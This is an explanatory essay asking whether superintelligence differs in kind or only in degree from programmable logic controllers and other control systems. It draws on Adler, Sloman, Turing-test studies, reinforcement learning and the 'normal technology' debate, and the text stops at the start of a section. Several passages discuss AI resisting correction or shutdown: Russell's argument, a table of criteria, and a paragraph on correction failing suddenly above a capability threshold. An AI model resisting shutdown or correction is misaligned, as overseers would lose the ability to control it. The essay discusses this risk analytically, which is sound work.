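# Do Advanced AI Systems Differ in Kind or Only in Degree from Programmable Control Systems?

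## What is being compared: controllers, trained models and superintelligence

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that runs rules an engineer wrote for one machine or process. A superintelligence, if anyone built one, would outperform people at nearly everything. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would differ from a controller in kind, by having some property the controller lacks, or only in degree, by having more of a property both share.

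Between these two lie the AI systems now in use, which get most of their behaviour from data.

### The programmable logic controller

Engineers developed the programmable logic controller (PLC) in the late 1960s to replace relays. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. An electrician can wire relays together to build simple logic, such as a circuit that runs a motor only while a guard is shut. At Hydra-matic, the General Motors division that made automatic transmissions, cabinets full of relays controlled long lines of machines. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes one such line, which was 420 feet long and had 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. The relays ran hot and their contacts wore out. An hour's stoppage on one line cost about $96,000 in 1965 dollars, and any change to the logic required rewiring.

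In 1968 Hydra-matic's engineers wrote a specification for a replacement. It called for solid-state parts, at least 32 inputs and 16 outputs, 1K of memory and, above all, easy reprogramming. Three companies delivered prototypes in 1969. The Modicon 084, named for being the eighty-fourth project of the engineering firm Bedford Associates, came last, in November, though many histories call it the first PLC. Accounts differ on whether Bedford knew of General Motors' plans. Its co-founder Dick Morley wrote his memo describing such a controller on 1 January 1968. Ball says Bedford's sales manager was in the audience when General Motors presented its concept that May, but Dunn (2009), in *The father of invention*, reports that Morley's team did not know the General Motors paper existed. Dunn also records that Morley and his partner had one rule during the design, that the device was not a computer,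 and Morley wiped any blackboard that had the word on it.

The plant's electricians preferred the 084 because they could program it in ladder logic, a notation that looks like the relay diagrams they already knew. Its rivals had to be programmed in Boolean expressions on punched tape, and changing the program on one of them meant sending a memory board back to the manufacturer and waiting about a week.

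A PLC does the same thing over and over, and engineers call one repetition a scan. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, a paper on proving PLC programs correct, break the scan into four steps:

1. The PLC copies the state of all its inputs (buttons, limit switches, temperature sensors) into memory, as one frozen snapshot.
2. It runs the program from top to bottom, using only that snapshot and the values it has stored.
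3. It copies the results to its outputs, which drive valves, motors and lamps.
4. It handles communications and resets a watchdog timer, a countdown that signals a fault if a scan fails to finish.

Then it starts again. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. If a switch changes mid-scan, the program keeps using the old value until the next snapshot, a delay too short to matter for most machinery.

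Ladder logic draws the program as a series of rungs between two vertical rails, as though current flowed along each rung from left to right. Contacts on the rung test variables, and a coil at the right-hand end sets one. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, give the rule for reading a rung: contacts in series mean AND, and parallel branches mean OR. A rung for a pump that fills a tank might come to this:

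Pump = (Start OR Pump_previous) AND NOT Stop AND NOT TankFull

Start and Stop are push buttons, TankFull is a float switch near the top of the tank, and Pump_previous is the value of Pump at the end of the previous scan. The tank fills as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Moment | Start | Pump_previous | Stop | TankFull | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
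| The operator presses Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The operator has let go of Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water reaches the float switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The water level falls again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row puzzles beginners. Start has gone back to 0, yet the pump keeps running because Pump was 1 in the previous scan, and that value now keeps it on in place of the button. If the tank takes ten minutes to fill and a scan takes 20 milliseconds, the PLC computes this row about 30,000 times. Autonomy Logic's *Worked example* builds the same circuit for a motor, without the float switch, and places it in the first week of any PLC course.

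The trick depends on the PLC keeping stored values from one scan to the next. *K-ESBMC* (2026), a formal description of ladder logic, says that timing and sequencing are possible because latched coils, timers and counters persist in this way.

The last row shows that when the level drops, the pump stays off until somebody presses Start, because the engineer wrote no rule for refilling. If an operator holds both buttons down, the pump is off, because NOT Stop applies to everything before it. The rung has four two-valued inputs, which give sixteen cases, few enough to check one by one.

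Short programs can still surprise the people who write them. Dantas and colleagues trace a two-rung stairwell-light controller that ships with a commercial PLC board. Pressing a button should toggle the light. In the scan when the button is pressed, one coil sets the toggle to true, and a later coil reads that new value and sets it back to false. The toggle is false at the end of every scan, so the button can never turn the light on. The drawing doesn't show the fault, which comes entirely from the order in which the PLC runs its rules.

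### Thermostats, PID controllers and the layers above them

A household thermostat is simpler still. For example, it might switch the heating on when the room is below 19 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it was, which stops the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

Many processes need something smoother than on and off. The usual answer is the PID controller, whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

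output = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of error

The error is the target value minus the measured value, and Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer tunes for each process. Suppose a vat should stay at 60 °C and needs its heater at 30% power to replace the heat it loses.

- The proportional term pushes in proportion to the present error. Suppose it gives 10% power for each degree of error. On its own it supplies 30% only when the vat is 3 degrees too cold, so the vat settles at about 57 °C and stays there.
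- The integral term removes that leftover error. As long as the vat is too cold the accumulated error grows, and the heater's power grows with it. At 60 °C the error is zero, and the integral term alone is supplying the 30%.
- The derivative term responds to the trend. When the vat is warming quickly the error is shrinking, so this term is negative, and it cuts the power before the temperature overshoots.

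A PLC can run this formula as one block in its program. PLCs, thermostats, PID loops and similar software are narrow control systems, meaning each controls one process using rules or formulas that people wrote.

Supervisory software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from many controllers and lets operators watch and adjust a whole site. Safety instrumented systems, which OT Security Notes (2026) lists under emergency shutdown, bring a process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous.

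Frey (2014) writes in *Programmable Logic Controllers* that the PLC has been the primary workhorse of industrial automation since the 1970s. NIST, the American standards institute, groups industrial controllers with building automation and transport systems as "operational technology", meaning programmable systems that act on the physical world. It considers this technology vital to the country's critical infrastructure.

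### Trained models and AI agents

To build a trained model, people write the general form of a calculation but leave most of its numbers, called parameters, unset. A training procedure then uses data to set them. In guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) describe such systems as learning from data without explicit programming. That is a fair summary, though people do program the training procedure.

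A model with a single parameter shows how the procedure works. Suppose the model predicts how long a tank takes to fill, by the formula minutes = w × depth in metres, and the data contain one tank, 2 metres deep, that took 6 minutes. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1. The model then predicts 2 minutes, which is 4 too few, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to w, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The training program then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

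new w = old w − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1.8 and the prediction improves to 3.6 minutes. The next two steps take w to 2.28 and then about 2.57. Further steps bring it as close to 3 as anyone wants, although nobody typed in that value.

A large language model, the kind of trained model behind ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from the same kind of adjustment on a vastly larger scale. It has billions of parameters and is trained on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope of the error for every parameter at once. After many rounds of adjustment, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further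 on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

In most products the parameters then stay fixed, and using the model means running a calculation with them. The same question can still get different answers because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, engineers usually build some randomness into the choice of each token.

Some modern PLCs run small trained models alongside their ordinary ladder logic, for instance to detect anomalies, so the two kinds of program cannot be distinguished by the machine they run on. The term "artificial intelligence" does not separate them either, because the same guidance also counts ladder logic as AI, though of a kind that does not learn.

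An AI agent is a trained model that software has connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a task with limited human direction. For example, a maintenance manager might ask one to find out why a pump stopped overnight. The software passes the request to a language model with a list of the available tools, such as a search of the alarm log and a database of repairs. The model outputs text, and if that text is a request to search the log, the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The model may then produce a query about past repairs or a request for a sensor's readings. The loop continues until the model produces a final report or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps. People wrote this loop, which is quite short and does not specify the order of the searches. That order depends on the model's output at each turn.

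For now, agents and narrow control systems mostly work in different parts of a company. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, language models typically belong in the business network, where they may work on data from the plant, while the models nearer the machinery are mainly small predictive ones.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition, which is partly why people disagree about whether early forms of AGI already exist. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with five levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman". A "competent" system outperforms half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. The researchers rated the ChatGPT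 of that time as "emerging".

The top of that scale is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in virtually every domain that matters. This definition covers only performance, and doesn't specify how such a system would work, whether it would have goals, how anyone would build it, or how large a gap counts as "greatly".

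Narrow control systems run in nearly every factory and utility, and engineers have half a century of experience with them. Trained models and AI agents also exist, but they are advancing so fast that a description of their abilities may be out of date within months. Superintelligence is hypothetical, so any claim about how it would differ from a PLC rests on argument or on extrapolation from existing systems.

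People give three main answers to this question. One is that the difference is only of degree, because a thermostat, a programmable logic controller, a language model and a superintelligence all compute outputs from inputs and differ only in how much they compute and how wide a range of situations they handle. Another is that a superintelligence would differ in kind, because it would have properties that no controller has in any amount, such as the ability to redesign itself or to pursue a goal by means its makers never foresaw. The third is that today's AI, however capable, is still automation, but a general intelligence would differ in kind.

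## What would count as a difference in kind

Which of these answers is right depends partly on what people mean by a difference in kind. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler carefully defined the term in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about whether humans differ in kind from other animals. He also discussed machines, because he thought a machine could settle that question.

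### Adler's scheme

Two runways of different lengths differ in degree, while a triangle and a circle differ in kind because only the triangle has angles. Both examples come from Adler's *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), a later book on the same subject.

Some differences in kind, however, have a difference in degree underneath them, and some differences in degree are so large that they look like differences in kind. Adler therefore ended up with four categories. Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, put them into logical notation in *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968). In words, for any two things x and y, they come to this:

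| Difference | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In degree | x and y both have property P, and x has more of it | A longer and a shorter runway |
| Apparent difference in kind | The same, but the gap is large and nothing in between exists | The sizes of mice and elephants, if every animal of middling size had died out |
| Superficial difference in kind | x has property Q and y lacks it. Both have P, but only x is above a critical value of P, and this explains why only x has Q | Water flows and ice does not, because the molecules in water move more |
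| Radical difference in kind | x has Q and y lacks it, and no critical value of an underlying P is enough to explain this | Human conceptual thought, if Adler was right about it |

"Superficial" is a slightly misleading word, because a superficial difference in kind can still matter in practice. The difference between ice and liquid water, for example, determines whether someone can walk across a lake. Adler meant only that a difference in degree fully explains the difference in kind.

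A radical difference can also depend on some quantity, as long as that quantity doesn't fully explain it. Adler discussed dolphins in a 1967 lecture with the same title as the book (reprinted in 2007), because their brains are almost as heavy, relative to their bodies, as human brains. He said that if dolphins could talk, that would suggest that thought needs a brain above a certain relative weight. It would not show that such a brain is enough, since dolphins and people might both also have something non-physical.

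Adler hesitated to name a single radical difference in nature below the level of human beings. He was fairly confident that someone would find a difference in degree underlying any example he gave. A radical difference between people and animals would therefore be the only one in nature, and he admitted that a satisfactory explanation for it might not be found.

According to Adler, one property is enough to make a difference in kind, and further properties only make people more certain of it. Listing a hundred things that a superintelligence could do and a PLC can't therefore adds little to listing one, and it doesn't show that the difference is radical.

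### Economos's objections

Economos admired Adler's book but thought its categories were weaker than they looked. In mathematics, a difference in kind is usually necessary; seven, for example, is odd and could not have been even. Adler's definition, however, covers any property that one thing has and another happens to lack, so a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Similarly, if an engineer adds a small anomaly-detecting model to one of two identical PLCs, the two differ in kind by this definition until someone adds the same model to the other.

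Economos's more serious objection was to the idea of a radical difference. Suppose two PLCs of the same make run the same program in neighbouring cabinets. Only one is in the left-hand cabinet, and no threshold in an underlying quantity explains this difference. Under a strict reading of the definition, the two PLCs differ radically, as does every physical object from every other. She thought that limiting which properties count would probably fix this. For machines, it would be sensible to count only properties that affect what a system can do or how people have to manage it.

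Even then, the verdict may depend on how people describe the things they are comparing. For example, a glass of water has a temperature but a single water molecule doesn't. This looks like a radical difference partly because physicists define temperature only for large collections of molecules. Economos asked whether radical differences in general depend on the descriptive model in this way, and said she couldn't answer within Adler's framework.

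The same doubt arises with PLCs and AI, because two accurate descriptions of them support different answers. People who see only a difference in degree describe both as devices that turn inputs into outputs. An engineer who describes them by where their rules came from will tend to see a difference in kind.

### Adler's conversation test

In *The Challenge to the Computer*, an extract from the 1967 book (Adler, reprinted in 2004), Adler distinguished programmed computers from what he called robots. A programmed computer does only what its program specifies. It is faster than a person and makes fewer mistakes, and it extends human powers as a telescope does. A robot starts with a little "infant programming", like the connections a baby is born with, and learns the rest from experience and teaching. It can make mistakes that are not caused by a mechanical fault. A PLC running ladder logic is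 a programmed computer in Adler's sense, and he considered all such machines irrelevant to his question.

Adler took his test for robots from Descartes, who claimed in the seventeenth century that matter cannot think and challenged anyone who disagreed to build a machine that could hold a conversation. Nobody can predict what questions will come up in a conversation, and Adler thought that only a being with concepts could cope with this. A dog can learn to respond to triangles when it sees them, but a child who has never been to a kindergarten can learn what the word means from a description and then use it sensibly. To pass the test, a machine would not have to work like a brain.

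Adler also argued that concepts are not physical and that a brain alone cannot produce them. His reason was that the concept of a dog applies to dogs in general, so it is universal, whereas everything physical is some particular thing. Economos replied that a person who thinks about dogs in general is still having one particular thought in one particular brain, just as someone who says the word "dog" makes one particular sound. She saw no need for the universal itself to be in the brain.

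Adler said he would be proved wrong if a robot learned to converse as people do. Its builders would know that they had put only material parts into it, and he dismissed the idea that a non-physical factor had somehow entered it as a belief in ghosts or pixies. He would then have to accept that conceptual thought needs no immaterial factor, and that people differ only superficially in kind from the rest of nature. Repeated failure to build such a robot would make an immaterial factor more probable but would not prove it. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years.

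Adler had in mind the mathematician Alan Turing's version of the test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is the person. An interrogator who can only guess will be right half the time.

### Language models and the test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two experiments of this form, on separate groups of people. Each participant chatted for five minutes with another person and one of four programs at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. Three of the programs were language models. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses hand-written rules to turn a user's statements into questions.

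When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%, both significantly below chance.

The same two researchers had earlier found that language models passed as human less often than people did. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and people passed in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to a single partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

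These results are weaker evidence of conceptual thought than they may seem. Five minutes is a short test, and participants in the 2023 experiment judged mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits. Jones and Bergen accepted that the test has limits as a measure of intelligence. Even ELIZA, which follows a few hand-written rules, passed for human in nearly a quarter of games.

Adler's standard was even looser. He said interrogators would have to be right 85% or 90% of the time to show that they weren't guessing. The participants in 2025 were right about ELIZA only 77% of the time, so ELIZA would have passed by his standard.

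Still, Adler wanted a machine that could take any question, and people now ask language models about almost every subject and get fitting answers. The models also come close to his description of a robot, since they get their behaviour from training and make mistakes when nothing is broken. They fit it less well in one respect, because a model used with fixed parameters does not go on learning from experience as a child does.

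If language models converse, Adler's case for an immaterial factor is weaker, whether or not the models have concepts. If they do have concepts, as Adler's reasoning implies, then concepts need nothing immaterial. If they converse without concepts, Adler loses his reason for crediting people with them. He credited people with concepts because he saw no other way to explain how they talk, and he denied concepts to animals because he could explain their behaviour without them.

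A defender might reply that the models learned from text that people wrote, so human thought entered the models through their training data. But children also learn to talk from other people, and Adler required his robot to be teachable.

A PLC and a language model could differ more than superficially in kind even though both are entirely material. Adler went straight from "no immaterial factor" to "a superficial difference", as though a threshold in some quantity must explain every difference in kind between material things. But a bicycle and a padlock differ in how their parts are arranged, and nobody can turn one into the other by increasing a quantity.

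### Sloman's many discontinuities

In a 1984 paper, Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, argued that the space of possible minds has many boundaries, rather than a single one between things with minds and things without. He also rejected the idea that everything shades into everything else: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds*, 2022). The space has many extremes too, and thermostats and engine speed controllers lie near one of them. Sloman's account centred on how systems are arranged, and he wanted researchers to work out what each sort of system can and can't do, then explain which mechanisms make the difference.

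A later paper, *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002), divides the architecture of an animal or robot into three layers:

- Reactive mechanisms respond automatically when certain conditions hold.
- Deliberative mechanisms consider what would happen if the system did one thing or another, and form plans.
- Meta-management mechanisms monitor and evaluate the system's other processes, and can partly redirect them.

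Some animals, perhaps including insects, have only the reactive layer, as do a household thermostat and the PLC that fills a tank. The rung that stops the pump computes one value from four others, without comparing a future in which the pump stops with one in which the tank overflows. An engineer could add a thousand more rungs of the same sort, and the program still couldn't evaluate an action before taking it. It would need a different sort of part to do that, such as a model of the tank that it can run forward in time.

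Some industrial controllers plan as well as react. Oil refineries use model predictive control, in which the controller simulates the effects of various settings and chooses the best. So the ability to plan does not neatly separate AI from control systems, although the controller's model covers only the process it was built for.

Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains why designers add the monitoring layer. A single controller that handles every circumstance becomes very complicated, so it is often simpler to add a second mechanism that monitors the first and changes its settings. Some PID controllers do this when they retune their own constants. A PLC's watchdog timer is a very simple monitor. Catriona Kennedy, who worked with Sloman, designed a more elaborate security system in which several monitors check both the main program and one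 another. Each can repair the others by restoring their original code, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once.

Another of Sloman's boundaries concerns information about information. Suppose a man believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. Anyone predicting his actions has to represent his belief without sharing it. An ordinary PLC program can store the fact that a tank is full, but it has no general way to store the fact that the operator wrongly believes the tank is empty.

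Sloman's work also bears on Economos's worry about description. A chess program runs on a physical computer, but "checkmate" is not a term of physics, and nobody could derive the rules of chess from physical laws. Sloman held that events in such a program are still real and have effects, just as poverty can cause theft. If he was right, engineers may compare a PLC with a language model by their software architecture, even though both are physically just transistors switching. They still have to choose which abilities to compare. In Sloman's view, words like "intelligence" and "consciousness" cover loose clusters of abilities, so there may be no answer to exactly which systems have them. He recommended defining narrower concepts and asking about those.

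It isn't obvious where a missing layer belongs in Adler's scheme. Adler sometimes described a radical difference as one that arises because one thing has something in its make-up that the other lacks. A planning mechanism that an engineer has to add on purpose seems to fit that description, though there is nothing mysterious about it. But nobody adds such mechanisms one at a time to trained models. If large models plan ahead and small models of the same design don't, a threshold in size explains a difference that would have required a new part in a hand-built system.

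### Five criteria

Arguments about whether a superintelligence would differ in kind from a PLC mostly concern five things: where a system's behaviour comes from, how general it is, whether it has goals, whether it can improve itself, and whether people can correct it. In each case, the difference could be one of degree, a difference in kind that results from crossing a threshold (Adler's "superficial" difference in kind), or a radical difference in kind.

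| Criterion | What would suggest a degree | What would suggest a threshold | What would suggest a radical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of behaviour | Behaviour changes gradually as engineers replace written rules with trained parts | Above some amount of data or number of parameters, a model copes with cases nobody planned for, and smaller models of the same design can't | Trained systems have an ability that hand-written ones lack, and no amount of data, size or computing explains it |
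| Generality | The range of tasks widens steadily as systems grow | Above a certain size, systems start to learn new kinds of task without anyone rebuilding them | Some systems can learn almost any task, others of equal size and training can't, and no other quantity separates them |
| Goals | Systems hold to a target, as a thermostat does, against more and more kinds of disturbance | Above some level of planning ability, systems pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them | A system adopts goals that its design, training and circumstances together fail to explain |
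| Self-improvement | Each round of improvement makes the next one only a little easier, or no easier | Growth starts to feed on itself once the returns to research pass a critical value | A redesigned system gains an ability that no measured quantity in it or its predecessors explains |
| Correction by people | Correcting a system takes more effort as its abilities grow | Correction works up to some level of ability and fails above it | Some systems resist correction and others of equal ability don't, and no measured quantity accounts for it |

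The origin of behaviour is an awkward case, because an engineer could in principle type a trained model's parameters into a program by hand, and the copy would behave in the same way. If origin makes a radical difference, it must do so through something other than what the finished program computes, such as how well people can predict or explain the results.

Whether having goals counts as a difference in kind depends on the definition of a goal. At least one pioneer of AI said that a thermostat has beliefs, and anyone who thinks it also has goals will see only differences in degree between its goals and those of more advanced systems.

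A threshold can also result from how people measure performance. Suppose an AI agent must get all ten steps of a repair job right, and its errors at different steps are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes about 11% of jobs (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A researcher who scores single steps sees a moderate improvement, while one who counts finished jobs sees an unreliable tool become reliable. The plant's manager may well reorganise the maintenance department around an agent that finishes nine jobs in ten, even though its accuracy per step has improved only in degree.

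Evidence for a radical break will always be indirect, for much the same reason Adler gave about failed machines. Researchers can show that size, data and computing time do not explain a new ability, but a quantity nobody has thought to measure might still explain it. Each explanation they rule out strengthens the case for a radical break.

It would be more dangerous for correction to fail suddenly at some threshold of ability than to get slightly harder with each more capable system. Engineers can notice a gradual trend and stop. But if correction works perfectly below the threshold, tests on weaker systems won't reveal the problem, and engineers may first discover it in a system that people can no longer switch off.

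## The case that the difference is only one of degree

Those who see only a difference of degree point out that a programmable logic controller (PLC) and a superintelligence would both be human-made programs running on computers. They add that even earlier technologies that looked revolutionary took decades to change how people live.

### From feedback control to reinforcement learning

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which could do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in this sense, and so are modern PLCs. An engineer who attached enough memory to a PLC could run a language model on it. A PLC that does 10 million arithmetic operations a second would take 200 seconds per token to run a small model that needs 2 billion operations for each one. The engineer would have to spread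 the work for each token over about 10,000 scans to keep the watchdog timer from signalling a fault. But given the same random choices, the PLC would produce the same text as a data centre.

Hardware doesn't separate advanced AI systems from programmable control systems. But a payroll program and a chess program also run on the same computer, and nobody concludes from this that they differ only in degree. The case for a difference of degree therefore has to rest on something the programs themselves share, and the best candidate is some mathematics from the 1950s.

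A thermostat or PID controller responds to the error it has now. Engineers also wanted controllers that choose the best series of actions over time, such as the way to get a rocket to a given height on the least fuel. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, found that such a problem breaks down into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the total discounted reward that someone in state s can expect if they always choose the best action. Control engineers usually write the equation with costs to minimise, which changes only the signs.

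For example, suppose a pump in good condition earns 10 a week and has a 20% chance of being worn by the next week. A worn pump earns 4 a week and stays worn, unless the manager gives up a week's earnings and pays 5 to make it good again. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 × V(worn) and −5 + 0.9 × V(good)

The solution is about 77.1 for a good pump and 64.4 for a worn one. Repairing a worn pump now is worth 64.4, while running it for another week first is worth 62.0, so the manager should repair it now.

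A control engineer who solves this already knows the earnings and probabilities, from physics or from maintenance records. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to know them. The program tries actions, observes what happens, and corrects its estimates. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, it keeps an estimate for each action in each state and updates it like this:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

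Suppose the program's estimate for repairing a worn pump is 50. It tries a repair, which costs 5 and leaves the pump in good condition. Its best estimate for a good pump is 70, so the result suggests a value of −5 + 0.9 × 70 = 58, which is 8 more than the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 50.8. This update is a kind of feedback control, since the program multiplies an error by a constant, much as a PID controller's proportional term does. If the program keeps trying every action and shrinks its steps suitably, the estimates converge on Bellman's values.

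Later researchers replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, which could handle far more states. Developers also use reinforcement learning when they train language models on problems with checkable answers. So we can trace a path from the thermostat to the AI agent, and no step along it obviously introduces a different kind of machinery.

The history is less direct than this account suggests. Language models get much of their ability from predicting text, a method that owes more to statistics than to control theory, and some of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to them doesn't use Bellman's values. A continuous history also doesn't prove that the difference is only one of degree. Evolution connects bacteria to people through small steps, but most biologists would still say that people have some properties bacteria lack.

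Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also stresses what these fields share. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that control theory, AI, statistics and economics all use the same "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell thinks this is a mistake, because people can't write down everything they care about and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. It will also have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off. On his view, the flaw was tolerable in weak machines but becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, even if the design stays the same.

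### AI as normal technology

Even if the programs differ in kind, their effects on society might differ only in degree. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but reject the idea that it is something like a separate species.

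*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In slides with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and gives each stage its own measures and limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
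| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Their main example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Owners saw large gains only when they reorganized whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training. Ladder logic spared the first PLC users some retraining of this kind.

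Progress also slows where errors are dangerous. By playing against itself for a few hours, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could let the cars crash millions of times. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

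Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to make a computer do something new. This supports the degree view because PLCs and AI can both be compared by how much effort they require. The PLC was a step up from relays. Machine learning replaced written rules with examples, and with a language model a request in English is often enough. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the ladder leads to a machine that can do everything without further programming. For instance, social media recommendation systems use fairly general trained models, but people still had to write roughly a million lines of code around them.

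Their other main distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They note that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and knowledge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that its power must increase too, because people decide what to connect a system to and what it may do. In the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already give the fast parts to narrow automatic systems and keep people in charge of the whole.

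The view that AI is normal technology supports the degree view less than it may appear to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Electricity and the internet differ in kind by Adler's definition, and both are normal in this sense. So AI could differ in kind from a PLC and still be normal technology, provided that it spreads slowly and people keep control of it.

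### Whether automation changed between 1999 and 2019

Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson tested one version of the continuity claim in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020). They reasoned that if a new kind of automation had arrived, it should have begun to affect different kinds of job. They used 1,505 expert reports from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. They then looked for the best predictors of those reports among pay, employment, two published measures of vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features.

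Pay, employment and the two vulnerability measures explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 job features explained about 55%, and they were features an engineer in the 1970s would have expected to matter, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The same features predicted automation throughout the twenty years. Jobs became somewhat more automated, but mainly because they changed in ways that suited the old kind of automation. Increases in automation didn't predict changes in pay or employment.

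This is good evidence that there was no break before 2020. But we can learn almost nothing from it about language models, because few workplaces used them until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A new study of the same kind could show whether clerical and professional jobs now depend on different features.

### The plain-tool argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a blunter case to a wide audience. He says AI is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. It doesn't want anything, he argues, because it is not alive and evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival. He calls it a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill people, and says it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

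Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rates AI's abilities highly but has little fear of it. In the 2026 interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk notes that Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet Kaplan thinks the risk of AI wiping out humanity is about the same as the risk of aliens landing tomorrow and doing it.

Andreessen is right that code has no evolved instinct to survive, but a system can do harm without wanting to. A chess program isn't alive, and it still captures its opponent's queen. What a system does depends on its program and on what people have connected it to. Andreessen's argument also assumes that people control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and say that people will spend a growing share of their work doing so.

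Andreessen doesn't seem to think of AI as a modest tool either. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, quote him calling it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

### The "profoundly abnormal" reply

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the writer Scott Alexander and several co-authors. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent.

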